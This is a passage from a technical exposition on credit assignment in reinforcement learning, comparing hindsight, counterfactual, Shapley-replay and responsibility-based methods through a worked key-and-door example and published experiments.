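where Φ is a summary of the rest of the episode and V(s, Φ) is the expected return given both the state and the summary. The summary must be independent of the action: once one knows the state, Φ must not help to guess what the agent did. Megan's talent passes this test because Alice didn't cause it. The final score fails it. A baseline that included the score would already contain the effect of Alice's own play, and subtracting it would remove her contribution along with Megan's. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, since the agent treats everything as chance.

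The method uses three networks. The first computes Φ from the whole episode, and the algorithm trains it to help the second network, the baseline, predict the return. The third predicts the action from Φ, and a penalty removes any information in Φ that makes this prediction better than the policy's own probabilities. If Φ is independent of the action, the average update stays correct and the credit is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

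In the key-and-door game, the random agent's choice of door helps to predict the result and is independent of whether the agent took the key. So suppose Φ records the door when the algorithm assigns credit to the first two actions. For the door step, no information that is independent of the choice of door is useful.

| Action in the earned win | Baseline given Φ | Credit | Drop when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
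| Take the key | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Glance left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open door A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the agent picks its doors at random, the key now gets credit. Each credit is half of the single-swap drop, because the policy's average already includes the chosen action half the time. Mesnard and colleagues also describe a version that learns action values given Φ. With door A, the values are 1 for taking the key and 0.5 for leaving it, and the difference of 0.5 is the single-swap answer.

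In the lucky win, leaving the key also gets 0.25, even though it lowered the chance of winning with door A. This happens because Φ doesn't include the coin. Adding the coin to Φ whenever the episode reveals it would break the rule, since only episodes without the key reveal it. One variant in the paper avoids this by learning a model of the hidden chance events and drawing a plausible value for each. It would draw a random coin result for the earned win and a favorable one for the lucky win, and leaving the key would then get 0.

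The rule becomes more restrictive when an agent adapts its later actions to earlier ones. If the agent always opened door A when it had no key, its choice of door would partly reveal its first action. Φ could then no longer simply record the door, and recording the door was what brought out the key's role.

Mesnard and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. Random noise changes its reward, and the agent then receives feedback that mixes the number, its answer and the noise. More noise made the standard method perform much worse but hardly affected the new one. With almost no noise, the new method did slightly worse than the standard one because its summary wasn't perfectly independent of the action, so the method attributed part of the agent's own success to chance. Weakening the independence penalty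 made performance much worse.

A larger test used the key-to-door task, with ten apples to collect between the key and the door. Opening the door gave a reward of 1. In the harder version, each apple gave a reward of either 1 or 10, chosen at random and fixed for the episode, so the apple rewards obscured the effect of the key. Standard actor-critic training needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door. The new method quickly and consistently learned to open it, and also beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple gave a reward of 1, the standard method solved the task and the new one matched it, but the two hindsight versions struggled even to collect the apples.

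Quantile credit assignment, which Mesnard and other colleagues proposed in 2023, measures luck from the return itself. A network learns the range of returns that can follow each action, and a return near the top of the range for the chosen action means the agent was lucky. The algorithm compares the actual return with what the policy would get at the same level of luck. In the lucky win, this removes the coin's effect, so door A gets no credit. But the key still gets no credit in the earned win. Taking and leaving the key have the same range of returns, half wins and half losses, so an equally lucky agent without the key would also have won. The quantiles don't distinguish picking the right door with the key from winning the coin flip without it.

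### False credit from detailed states

The state-conditioned version has a weakness that grows as states contain more information. Suppose the final state in the key-and-door game also records some of what the agent did. The weights (the hindsight ratio minus 1) then change as follows.

| What the final state records | Earned win: key, glance, door A | Lucky win: no key, glance, door A |
|---|---|---|
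| Only the result | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The result and whether the agent has the key | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The result and every action | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The rules of the game are the same in every row. In the bottom row, the final state reveals every action, so the hindsight probability of each action is 1 and even the glance gets full credit. The glance was necessary for reaching that exact state, in which the agent has won after glancing left, but not for winning. The middle row looks better for the earned win because the key gets credit, but leaving the key gets the same credit in the lucky win.

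Meulemans and colleagues call these spurious contributions. They prove that if every sequence of actions leads to its own state, a slightly simplified form of the method is identical to REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Most realistic environments come close to this, because a camera image or a robot's exact position differs a little after almost any action. The problem is hard to avoid because a good policy depends on such detail.

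Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the rewarding event, u, instead of the full state:

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The event can be the size of the reward or learned features of the object that provided it. The event must contain enough information to predict the reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove for a simplified case that any further information only adds noise.

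In the key-and-door game, COCOA gives the top row of the table, so the glance gets no credit. The key gets none either, because taking it doesn't change a random agent's average chance of winning. If the agent takes the key half the time and always opens door A, the weight is +1/3 for taking the key and −1/3 for leaving it. Leaving the key then gets negative credit for the lucky win, because it made winning less likely.

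The main experiment uses a one-dimensional key-to-door task. The agent can pick up a key in the first step, then passes apples to its left or right, and at the end opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. When the distance between key and door is 100, each apple gives a reward of 0.02 or 0.18 at random, and the treasure gives only 0.04. An agent that collects every apple has a return of about 10, and the treasure accounts for less than half a percent of it.

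Meulemans and colleagues first gave each method exact values for the quantities it normally has to learn, so that learning errors couldn't affect the comparison. Across 30 runs, COCOA learned to get the treasure almost at once, as fast as a method that used the exact action values. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE, and none of the three learned to pick up the key reliably. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so the state-conditioned version credited the first action for every apple as well as for the treasure. COCOA also did best when each method had to learn these quantities. As the distance increased from 20 to 100, the share of treasures collected fell for all the other methods but stayed fairly stable for COCOA.

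A second task tested the credits more directly. The agent made choices in five different contexts, and the reward for each choice arrived later, mixed in with rewards from other contexts. COCOA's learned weights correctly linked choices only to rewards from the same context, while the state-conditioned version's weights also linked them to rewards from other contexts. Because the researchers knew which choices affected which rewards, this result is evidence about the credits as well as about how fast the agent learned.

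The choice of event can still cause problems. When the treasure gave the same reward as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that used only the size of the reward couldn't distinguish between them and performed worse, while the version with learned features kept working. If every state has its own slightly different reward, even the size of the reward can reveal the agent's actions, which brings back false credit. Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA still gave a clearer learning signal than the other methods when its weights were considerably wrong.

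### What "counterfactual" means in these methods

Hindsight credit assignment and COCOA compare the probability of an outcome after one action with its probability under the policy as a whole. Both probabilities are averages over many episodes. Meulemans and colleagues show that COCOA's weights, like accurate action values, measure causal effects on average if the state includes everything that influences the choice of action. The weights don't describe what would have happened in the recorded episode if the agent had acted differently.

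Mesnard and colleagues also distinguish "what would happen if" from "what would have happened if", and they place ordinary action values in the first category. Their method comes closer to the second. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the causal model, the action value given Φ is the expected counterfactual return for someone who has observed only Φ. In the key example, this is the expected return had the agent left the key, in an episode where it opened door A. The value is the same for every episode with the same summary Φ, so it is only as specific to the earned win as Φ is.

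Later papers disagree about how to classify these methods. Selvakumar writes that Counterfactual Credit Assignment and COCOA both address a counterfactual question. Li and colleagues compared all of the methods in 2026 and say that none is grounded in the counterfactuals of a structural causal model. That judgment fits hindsight credit assignment and COCOA, but it seems too harsh on Mesnard and colleagues' Counterfactual Credit Assignment, which starts from such a model and then gives up part of the episode's detail so that the agent doesn't have to learn the model. In its discussion of hindsight methods for language models, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causal contribution.

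Meulemans and colleagues leave extending COCOA to full counterfactuals for future work. Doing so would require inferring the chance events that helped produce the recorded trajectory.

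## Counterfactual replay and Shapley credit

Hindsight methods calculate credit from averages over many episodes. Li and colleagues instead take one recorded episode, rerun it in a simulator with some of its actions replaced, and measure how much the return changes. They compare this to chess masters reviewing finished games to see where other moves would have led. The method treats the task as a structural causal model, so a replay can keep some of the chance events of the original episode. It then uses Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint result, to divide the change in return among the actions. Li and colleagues presented the method at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

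### The replay rule

A replay needs a comparison policy to supply the replacement actions. This can be random behaviour, some fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, which is what Li and colleagues use in training. One first chooses a set of steps whose actions will be replaced. The replay then starts in the recorded first state and does the following at each step:

1. If the step is in the set, the replay draws an action from the comparison policy.
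2. If the step isn't in the set, the replay reuses the recorded action as long as the state is the same as in the record. In any other state, it draws an action from the agent's policy.
3. If both the state and the action match the record, the replay reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones.

A replay can leave the recorded path and rejoin it by chance, and it then goes back to reusing recorded events. The drop for a set of steps is the recorded return minus the average return over replays.

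Take the earned win, for an agent that chooses everything at random and serves as its own comparison.

| Actions replaced in the earned win | Average return | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Key | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Door | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key and door | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the replay redraws only the key action from the comparison policy, it draws "take the key" again half the time and ends in the recorded win. Otherwise the agent has no key and wins with probability 0.5, so the average is 0.75. The drop of 0.25 is half the single-swap drop because the comparison policy repeats the agent's action half the time. Replacing the glance as well changes none of these numbers.

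### Dividing the drop with Shapley values

The drops for the key and the door add up to 0.75, but replacing both actions lowers the return by only 0.5. Single swaps had the same trouble, with drops that added up to 1.5 for one win. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for games in which several players earn something together. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and give each player the amount by which the total rises when they join. This amount depends on who joined earlier, so one averages it over all possible orders:

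credit of step t = average over all orders of [drop(earlier steps and t) − drop(earlier steps)]

"Earlier" here means earlier in the imagined order, not in the episode. The shares add up to the total. Two players who always contribute the same amount get equal shares, and a player who never contributes gets nothing.

In the earned win, only the order of the key and the door matters. If the key comes first, it gets 0.25, and adding the door raises the drop to 0.5, so the door gets the other 0.25. If the door comes first, it gets the whole 0.5 and the key gets nothing. Averaging over all orders gives 0.125 for the key, 0 for the glance and 0.375 for the door.

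These credits add up to 0.5 because the method divides up the difference between a win and the agent's average result, and the agent wins half the time. The credits also depend on what the agent did later. If it had taken the key and then opened door B, the key would have received −0.125 and the door −0.375. The key's advantage is the average of its two credits, which is why it was zero.

An episode of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ possible sets of steps, so Li and colleagues sample them. Each replay updates the credit of every step. They sample sets with very few or nearly all of the steps more often, because the Shapley formula gives those sets the most weight. A critic can estimate the later part of a replay, which reduces noise but adds the critic's errors.

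In most of the training experiments, the algorithm uses a single replay per episode. An estimate from one replay doesn't explain the episode. If that replay replaces both the key and the glance and ends in a loss, the glance gets credit along with the key, and only averaging over many replays brings the glance's credit back to zero. Li and colleagues used 4,096 sampled sets to show the credits themselves.

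### What the credits should satisfy

Most of the criteria that Li and colleagues use to judge credit come from earlier work on explaining events in general. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. In one example, Alice gets a flu shot, which usually prevents flu and never causes it, but she catches the flu anyway. Shapley values based on average effects give the shot a credit of −0.81 for her flu, as if it had worked against the illness. But anyone who catches the flu despite the shot would also have caught it without the shot, so it made no difference to Alice. Counterfactual Shapley values take account of what actually happened to her and give the shot zero credit.

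Li and colleagues ask for five properties:

1. An action that can't have affected the outcome gets no credit.
2. An action that did affect it gets some credit.
3. Unusual actions get more credit than routine ones with the same effect.
4. Actions with larger effects get more credit, if the comparison policy is the same.
5. The credits add up to the return minus the comparison policy's return.

The third property is normality, which Lee and colleagues take from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that people prefer abnormal causes in explanations. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause. Suppose the agent in the earned win usually opened door A, nine times out of ten. The credit for that choice would fall from 0.375 to 0.075, although opening door B would still have lost the game.

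The second property doesn't always hold, because an action's positive and negative contributions can cancel. Li and colleagues argue that an action that makes a difference in at least one set can't have zero credit, since every set has a positive weight in the average, but this doesn't rule out cancellation. Lee and colleagues claim only that credit is nonzero in almost all causal models, and they give an example of cancellation. It can also happen in the key-and-door game. Suppose the comparison policy always leaves the key and opens door B. The key adds 0.5 if it comes first in the order and takes away 0.5 if it comes after the door, since it helps with door A and hurts with door B. Its credit is therefore zero, even though the episode might well have been lost without it. Lee and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of the contributions next to their average, which would reveal the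 cancellation.

### The lucky win under different causal models

The credits for the earned win are the same whichever way the coin works, because the agent never used it. For the lucky win, the replay needs an assumption about what would have happened behind door B, because the rules of the game don't determine it.

Under the published replay rule, the simulator flips a new coin if the agent opens a different door, because that counts as a different action. Replacing the door lowers the average return to 0.75, because half of the replays open door A again and keep the recorded win, while the other half win half the time. Replacing the key action also gives 0.75, and replacing both gives 0.625. Leaving the key and opening door A each get 0.1875 credit.

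The door therefore gets positive credit in an episode where the choice of door did not affect the chance of winning. If the coin had fallen the other way, the door would have received −0.1875, so its credit averages zero over wins and losses, which is good enough for training. But someone who reads the credits of one lucky episode sees luck counted as the agent's contribution.

The published rule corresponds to a separate coin behind each door. Two other arrangements give a keyless agent exactly the same chances.

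| What decides the result without the key | Leave the key | Glance | Open door A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for both doors | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A separate coin for each door | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| A prize behind one door, placed at random | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent gets the same credits for guessing right as it got for using the key properly in the earned win. This is defensible because only one door had the prize, so choosing the other would have lost. But an observer could not determine which row is correct from any amount of play.

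Leaving the key gets credit in every row, which is odd because taking it would have guaranteed a win through door A. This happens because the rule also redraws the agent's later decisions. Once the agent has the key in the replay, the state differs from the record, so the agent chooses a door afresh and picks the wrong one half the time. A single swap, which keeps door A, would show that taking the key leads to a certain win.

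Li and colleagues state that their redrawing assumes chance events in different situations are independent. They point out that this places no restriction on the task, since any task's probabilities can be described that way. That is enough for an algorithm that only needs to find a good policy. But using the assumption to explain a single episode means choosing the middle row of the table without any evidence for it.

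The paper doesn't follow its own replay rule everywhere. In a one-step example, the return is 100 for heads or 0 for tails, plus the action, which is 0 or 1. The paper gives the action's effect as exactly 1, which requires using the same coin flip for both actions. Under the replay rule, this works only if the state already includes the flip. Otherwise, the simulator would flip again when the action changes. After heads and action 1, the return is 101, and replays with action 0 would average 50, so the action would get a credit of 51.

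Lee and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a trader who chooses between buying a stock and betting against it. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the choice doesn't change the average chance of a profit. Buying still gets a credit of 1/2 after a profitable purchase, because the opposite bet would have lost. If the choice were instead a coin flip unrelated to the profit, it would get 0. The two cases produce identical data, even in experiments. Lee and colleagues also prove a more general result: for variables with two values, observed frequencies alone give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. They recommend reporting the range of credits that the data and stated assumptions allow, which is 0 to 1/2 for the trader's choice.

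*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates such ranges for sequences of decisions. It bounds the probability of each counterfactual transition across all causal models that fit the decision process, and allows for uncertainty in the process's own probabilities, which are usually estimated from limited data. In the paper's sepsis treatment example, a different dose might have saved the patient under the best estimate of the probabilities, but under other estimates that the data also support, the patient would have deteriorated whatever the dose. The method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have reached a desired result under every admissible model.

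Without added assumptions, the ranges tend to be uselessly wide, often from 0 to 1. One assumption that Lally and colleagues add is counterfactual stability, under which the outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one observed. In the lucky win, door B is exactly as likely to win as door A, so under this assumption the agent would have won with door B too. That is the first row of the table, and the door gets no credit. This answer comes from the assumption and not from the data, though many people will find it natural. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that, in theory, a counterfactual has a definite outcome once all the chance events are known. In this example, though, nobody has a record of the coin behind the door the agent didn't open.

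### The choice of comparison policy

Even with an agreed causal model, the credits depend on what replaces the agent's actions. Suppose an agent has learned to take the key and open door A every time. If its own policy is the comparison, it gets no credit, because every replay repeats the recorded episode. Advantages have the same weakness. If the comparison is random behaviour, the same agent's credits are again 0.125, 0 and 0.375. If the comparison is an agent that takes the key and always opens door B, the door gets a credit of 1 and the key gets none.

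Li and colleagues show the effect in DoorKey, a standard test task in which an agent on a grid picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They analysed one optimal 13-step run on a 5-by-5 grid, with two comparison policies and 20 random seeds.

When the agent's steps were compared with random behaviour, nearly all of them received similar credit, because a random agent rarely makes progress in this task and every step had to be right for the run to succeed. Credit declined only after the agent had unlocked the door, since a random agent that close to the goal sometimes reaches it by chance.

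The other comparison policy was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal, ignoring walls. It can already reach the goal once the door is open, so the steps after the door received almost no credit. The credit went in equal parts to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would not have made. Under both comparisons, picking up the key got about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later, although the pickup brought no reward of its own and an eligibility trace would have given it less.

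Both sets of credits are correct, but the first compares the run with what an agent would achieve if it knew nothing, and the second with what it would achieve if it could only walk. Somebody investigating a failure would have to choose the relevant comparison before running the replays. If a warehouse robot dropped a crate, they might compare its run with the company's standard procedure, and the credits would then show which departures from the procedure mattered. The robot's own policy would be a poor choice for the comparison if the robot always makes the same mistake.

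### Does the credit train the right policy?

Li and colleagues replace the original rewards in PPO with the Shapley credits and call the result φ-PPO. They argue that this is safe by using a lemma about gradients, the directions in which training moves the policy. According to the lemma, updating each action in proportion to its own Shapley credit gives the same average update as using the full return.

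The proof doesn't establish this, because the lemma concerns each action's own credit and the proof concerns the sum of the credits. That sum equals the return minus the comparison's return, and the proof shows that applying it to every action gives the right average update. The door step in the key-and-door game shows the difference. For a random agent that holds the key, door A returns 1 and door B returns 0, which is 0.5 above and 0.5 below average. Updates based on the plain return therefore favour door A by 0.5. The Shapley credits for the two doors are 0.375 and −0.375. The missing 0.125 is credited to the key, and φ-PPO doesn't recover it at the door because it adds up only the credits of the current and later steps.

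If the agent is compared with itself, the error changes the size of an action's average Shapley credit but not its sign. The average credit equals the action's advantage multiplied by the average chance that a replay reaches that step in the recorded state, which is positive. At the door this chance is 0.75, because the replay always has the key when the door comes first in the order and has it half the time when the key comes first. In a task with a separate entry for every state, the credits therefore push the policy in the right direction everywhere, though more weakly in states that replays seldom reach. The exact equality in the lemma still doesn't hold, and a network that shares parameters among states could make different trade-offs between them.

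A related theorem is that the policies with the highest total credit also have the highest return. This is true if the comparison policy stays fixed. When each policy is its own comparison, total credit averages zero for every policy, so it can't rank them.

### SkillLuck and the Combinatorial Lock

The training results are therefore better evidence that the method works than the lemma is. Li and colleagues compared φ-PPO with ten other algorithms, including RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and both versions of hindsight credit assignment. They counted a run as a success if the agent chose the best action with more than 90 percent probability in every state where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

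The full version of SkillLuck has 100 steps, and each method was run with 50 random seeds. The skill branch still rewards the last action, while the luck branch gives a reward on a coin flip at the second step and is worth half as much as skilled play. Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward makes an episode's return vary by almost 30, while skill is worth at most 1. With this noise, all the other methods got worse, and φ-PPO had the highest success rate. Plain PPO and REINFORCE failed.

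The way the replay handles noise explains this result well. When it replaces only the last action, it keeps the recorded noise from all the earlier steps, so that noise cancels out of the difference between the two returns. Averages over separate episodes can't cancel it this way. But the replay draws new noise for any step whose action changes, so a useless action can get credit for noise in its own reward. The coin flip causes the same problem. The luck branch gives its reward at the second step, so the last action correctly gets no credit for the coin in any single episode, but the second action can get credit for it even though it is just as useless.

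In the Combinatorial Lock, the agent has to choose the correct action up to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1. At every step it can instead take a shortcut, which ends the episode with a reward of less than 0.5. Every run began with one perfect episode in the agent's memory, so the experiment tested whether a method could learn from a known success. With 20 seeds for each length, only φ-PPO still succeeded on locks longer than 10 steps, and all the other methods had collapsed by 15.

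φ-PPO had help in this task from a second component, which selects stretches of past episodes with large Shapley credits for further training. Without it, failures soon outnumbered the one perfect episode and φ-PPO failed as well. Adding the component to plain PPO didn't rescue PPO either, so the success required both. It was also expensive. The algorithm ran 16 replays per episode, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needed fewer episodes than its rivals but not less simulation overall. Performance declined on the longest locks because replacing actions nearly always breaks the sequence. For an agent that acts at random, replacing all 25 actions leaves it intact about once in 34 million replays.

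A third task, the Fork, comes closest to a clean test of whether the credit identifies a cause. Only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 obscures its effect. Over 1,000 runs, φ-PPO always learned the right first action, while REINFORCE learned it in about 58 percent of runs and PPO in about 5 percent. φ-PPO could hardly have done this unless its credits singled out the first action on average, but the result is little evidence about the credits in any one episode.

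### Scoring the other methods

Li and colleagues also scored earlier methods on the five properties, using the Fork task as the reference case. Their results for the main methods are below.

| Method | Nothing for non-causes | Something for causes | Normality | Scales with effect | Adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Direct Advantage Estimation | Partly | No | No | No | No |
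| RUDDER | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual Credit Assignment | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| COCOA | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the group's own method meets every criterion. This isn't surprising, since the group developed the method and the criteria together, and Shapley values satisfy the first and last criteria almost by construction. Other criteria would have favored a different method. For instance, the single-swap answer fails the last criterion, but it more directly addresses whether the agent would have won without the key.

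Some of the verdicts also depend on notation. The comparison uses the plain hindsight ratio for hindsight credit. This ratio is 1 for an irrelevant action, so in this form such an action can never get zero credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues' method subtracts 1 when it estimates an advantage, which gives an irrelevant action zero credit. The comparison includes that subtraction for COCOA, which passes the first test, but not for hindsight credit assignment, which passes only partly. The two methods do differ, for example in the false credit that hindsight methods give when states are very detailed, but a fair score would require writing both in the same form.

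The full mark for giving causes some credit needs a qualification because of the cancellations. The full mark for non-causes also needs one if that criterion is applied to single episodes. In the lucky win, the published rule gives the choice of door a credit of 0.1875, and whether this violates the criterion depends on which of the three causal models one accepts.

### Where replay is possible

The method needs a simulator that can return to any recorded state and continue from there with a different action. Games and grid worlds allow this, but a warehouse doesn't, because nobody can put the robot, the crate and the worn gripper back exactly as they were. One could replay the episode in a learned model of the warehouse, but the credits would then describe the model, including its mistakes.

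The independence assumption is also a practical limit. A slippery floor, for example, might affect every step of a robot's route. If the state doesn't include the floor's condition, a replay that changes one early step would resample that condition at every later step that no longer matches the record. It would then credit the early step with the effects of floor conditions that the robot couldn't have changed.

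All the tasks so far are small, with at most a few hundred states, and Li and colleagues leave video games and simulated robots to future work. Researchers have begun to apply Shapley values to the reasoning steps of language models. For example, *SSVPO* measures each step's contribution by reordering the steps.

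## Why a good learning signal can be a wrong explanation

For an agent that acts at random, the methods described so far give the key in the earned win a credit of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.405 or 0.5. Agents have learned successfully with all of them, which is possible because learning barely constrains the credit of any single step.

### The freedom to choose a baseline

Many of the methods train the policy with a policy gradient. After each episode, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

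Σₜ creditₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. If the credit is the return, the average move increases the expected return. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm can subtract a baseline b(s) from the return without changing this average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. In state s, the subtraction adds

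−b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = −b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

to the average, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1.

Suppose the agent is at the door step in the key-and-door game, has the key, and picks each door half the time. If its only parameter for this choice is the log-odds of door A, then ∇ log π is 0.5 for door A and −0.5 for door B.

| Baseline | Credit for door A (win) | Credit for door B (loss) | Move after door A | Move after door B | Average move |
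|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −9 | 10 | 9 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 1, door A gets no credit for the win, and the agent learns only from its losses. With a baseline of −9, even the losing door gets a credit of 9. The average move is the same in every row.

The three steps of the earned win happen in different states, so each can have its own baseline. The credits can therefore be any three numbers, such as 0 for the key, 10 for the glance and 0 for the door. The plain return gives each step a credit of 1. Replacing the return with its average after each action, then subtracting the state value, gives the advantages of 0, 0 and 0.5. The agent learns the same on average from all of these credits, because neither subtracting a baseline nor averaging the return changes the average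 update.

Some baselines work much better than others. With a baseline of −9, the moves of 5 and −4.5 nearly cancel, so the agent needs about 360 visits to the door before the typical error in the average move is as small as the average move itself, compared with a single visit when the baseline is 0.5.

Besides noise, sets of credits can differ in how quickly they make an agent commit to an action. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. With the least noisy baseline, the agent sometimes settles permanently on an inferior action, while a higher and noisier baseline always leads it to the best one. A low baseline makes most credits positive, so the agent tends to repeat its latest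 action. A higher baseline makes more of them negative, so the agent keeps trying alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that the state-value baseline helps this kind of training by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. One set of credits can therefore train an agent better than another because it prevents the agent from committing too early, which has nothing to do with what caused any outcome.

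### The freedom to move rewards

Algorithms can also move rewards from one step to another. RUDDER proves in its first theorem that this doesn't change which policies are best, as long as each episode's total reward stays the same. An algorithm could therefore put the whole reward on the first step, so that the three steps of each win get 1, 0 and 0. Taking the key and opening door A would still be the best policy.

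The theorem doesn't guarantee that every algorithm will find that policy. An algorithm that credits actions only with the rewards that follow them will find no difference between the doors, because the reward has already arrived. One that credits every action with the episode's total will learn as before.

Reward shaping offers a similar freedom. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that this addition never changes which policies are best. Suppose the state just after the agent takes the key has a potential of 5 and all other states have 0. Without discounting, the rewards are now 5 for taking the key, −5 for the glance and 1 for door A. The total is still 1, but an engineer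 who read these rewards as an explanation would think the glance had done serious harm.

Better learning is weak evidence that a method's credits identify causes. Many wrong credit assignments lead to the same policy, and some lead there faster than others for reasons unrelated to causation.

### When low noise points to a cause

One can reply that nobody trains agents with a baseline of −9. Researchers want credits with little noise, and a good way to get them is to stop crediting actions for things they didn't affect. The simplest case is what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the causality trick. An action can't affect rewards received before it, so leaving them out of its credit reduces the variance without changing the average update. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report that even an imperfect redistribution of reward speeds up learning enormously if it identifies the steps that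 caused the reward.

This reply is right about average effects. Once an algorithm has averaged out the noise from later events, what remains is the action's average effect under the policy. That tends to match the action's effect in a particular episode under four conditions:

- The state includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome.
- The action's effect doesn't depend much on later choices or chance events.
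- The policy still tries the alternatives.
- No other step would have been enough to produce the outcome.

Opening the door in the earned win meets all four conditions. Taking the key fails the second condition because it helps with door A and hurts with door B, and its advantage is 0. If an agent always takes the key and opens door A, both steps fail the third condition and have an advantage of 0.

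Credit can also speed up learning without singling out any step. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, divide each episode's return equally among its steps, then average the shares that each action in each state has received over many episodes. They call this credit non-committal. In a 50-by-50 grid where the only reward came after 150 steps, the agent learned better from these averages than from the original reward.

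In the earned win, each step gets a third of the credit, but over many episodes of random play the average share is 1/6 for taking the key, 1/6 for glancing while holding it, 1/3 for opening door A with it and 0 for opening door B with it. The averages correctly favour door A, even though the steps within each episode get equal credit. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) shows that equal division amounts to penalizing variation in the rewards of individual steps. Equal division is therefore a statistical precaution against noise, and using it doesn't require believing that the steps contributed equally.

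### Totals that need not add up

*Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) points out that research on causality in machine learning has paid little attention to actual causes. An actual cause belongs to a single episode, while a credit can be an average over many. Several steps can also be actual causes of the same reward, but credits often have to add up to the return, because a reward that an algorithm moves to one step is no longer available for another.

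Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. If the event isn't a cause at all, the degree is 0. In an election that ends 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so N is 0 and each voter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide. Shapley values would add up to one victory in both cases, with 1/6 for each winner in the first and 1/11 in the second.

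The same happens in the earned win. If the coin would have fallen badly, the agent would have lost without the key, and it would also have lost if it had opened door B. Each action then has a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of 2.

Degrees of responsibility are no more objective than credits. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and gives an example in which a small change in the model greatly changes the degree. One voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the smaller voter has no responsibility, because the larger block decides the result. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, because the larger one could have split 4–4, leaving the other three votes to decide. The degree would still be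 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly this way, but later experiments suggest that they also consider how many different changes would have made the event decisive.

### Two messages where one would do

Credit and responsibility differ most clearly when an agent does more than it needs to. Suppose an agent has two chances to send a message and takes each with probability 0.5. It gets a reward of 1 if it sends at least one message. In the recorded episode, it sends a message both times.

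| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drop if one removes it and keeps the other | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start, the agent has a 0.75 chance of sending at least one message. The first message raises this to 1, so its advantage is 0.25. After that, the agent gets the reward whatever it does, so the second message has an advantage of 0. Neither message passes the but-for test, since the other would have been enough. But if either message is removed, the outcome depends on the other. This takes one removal, so N is 1 and each message has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

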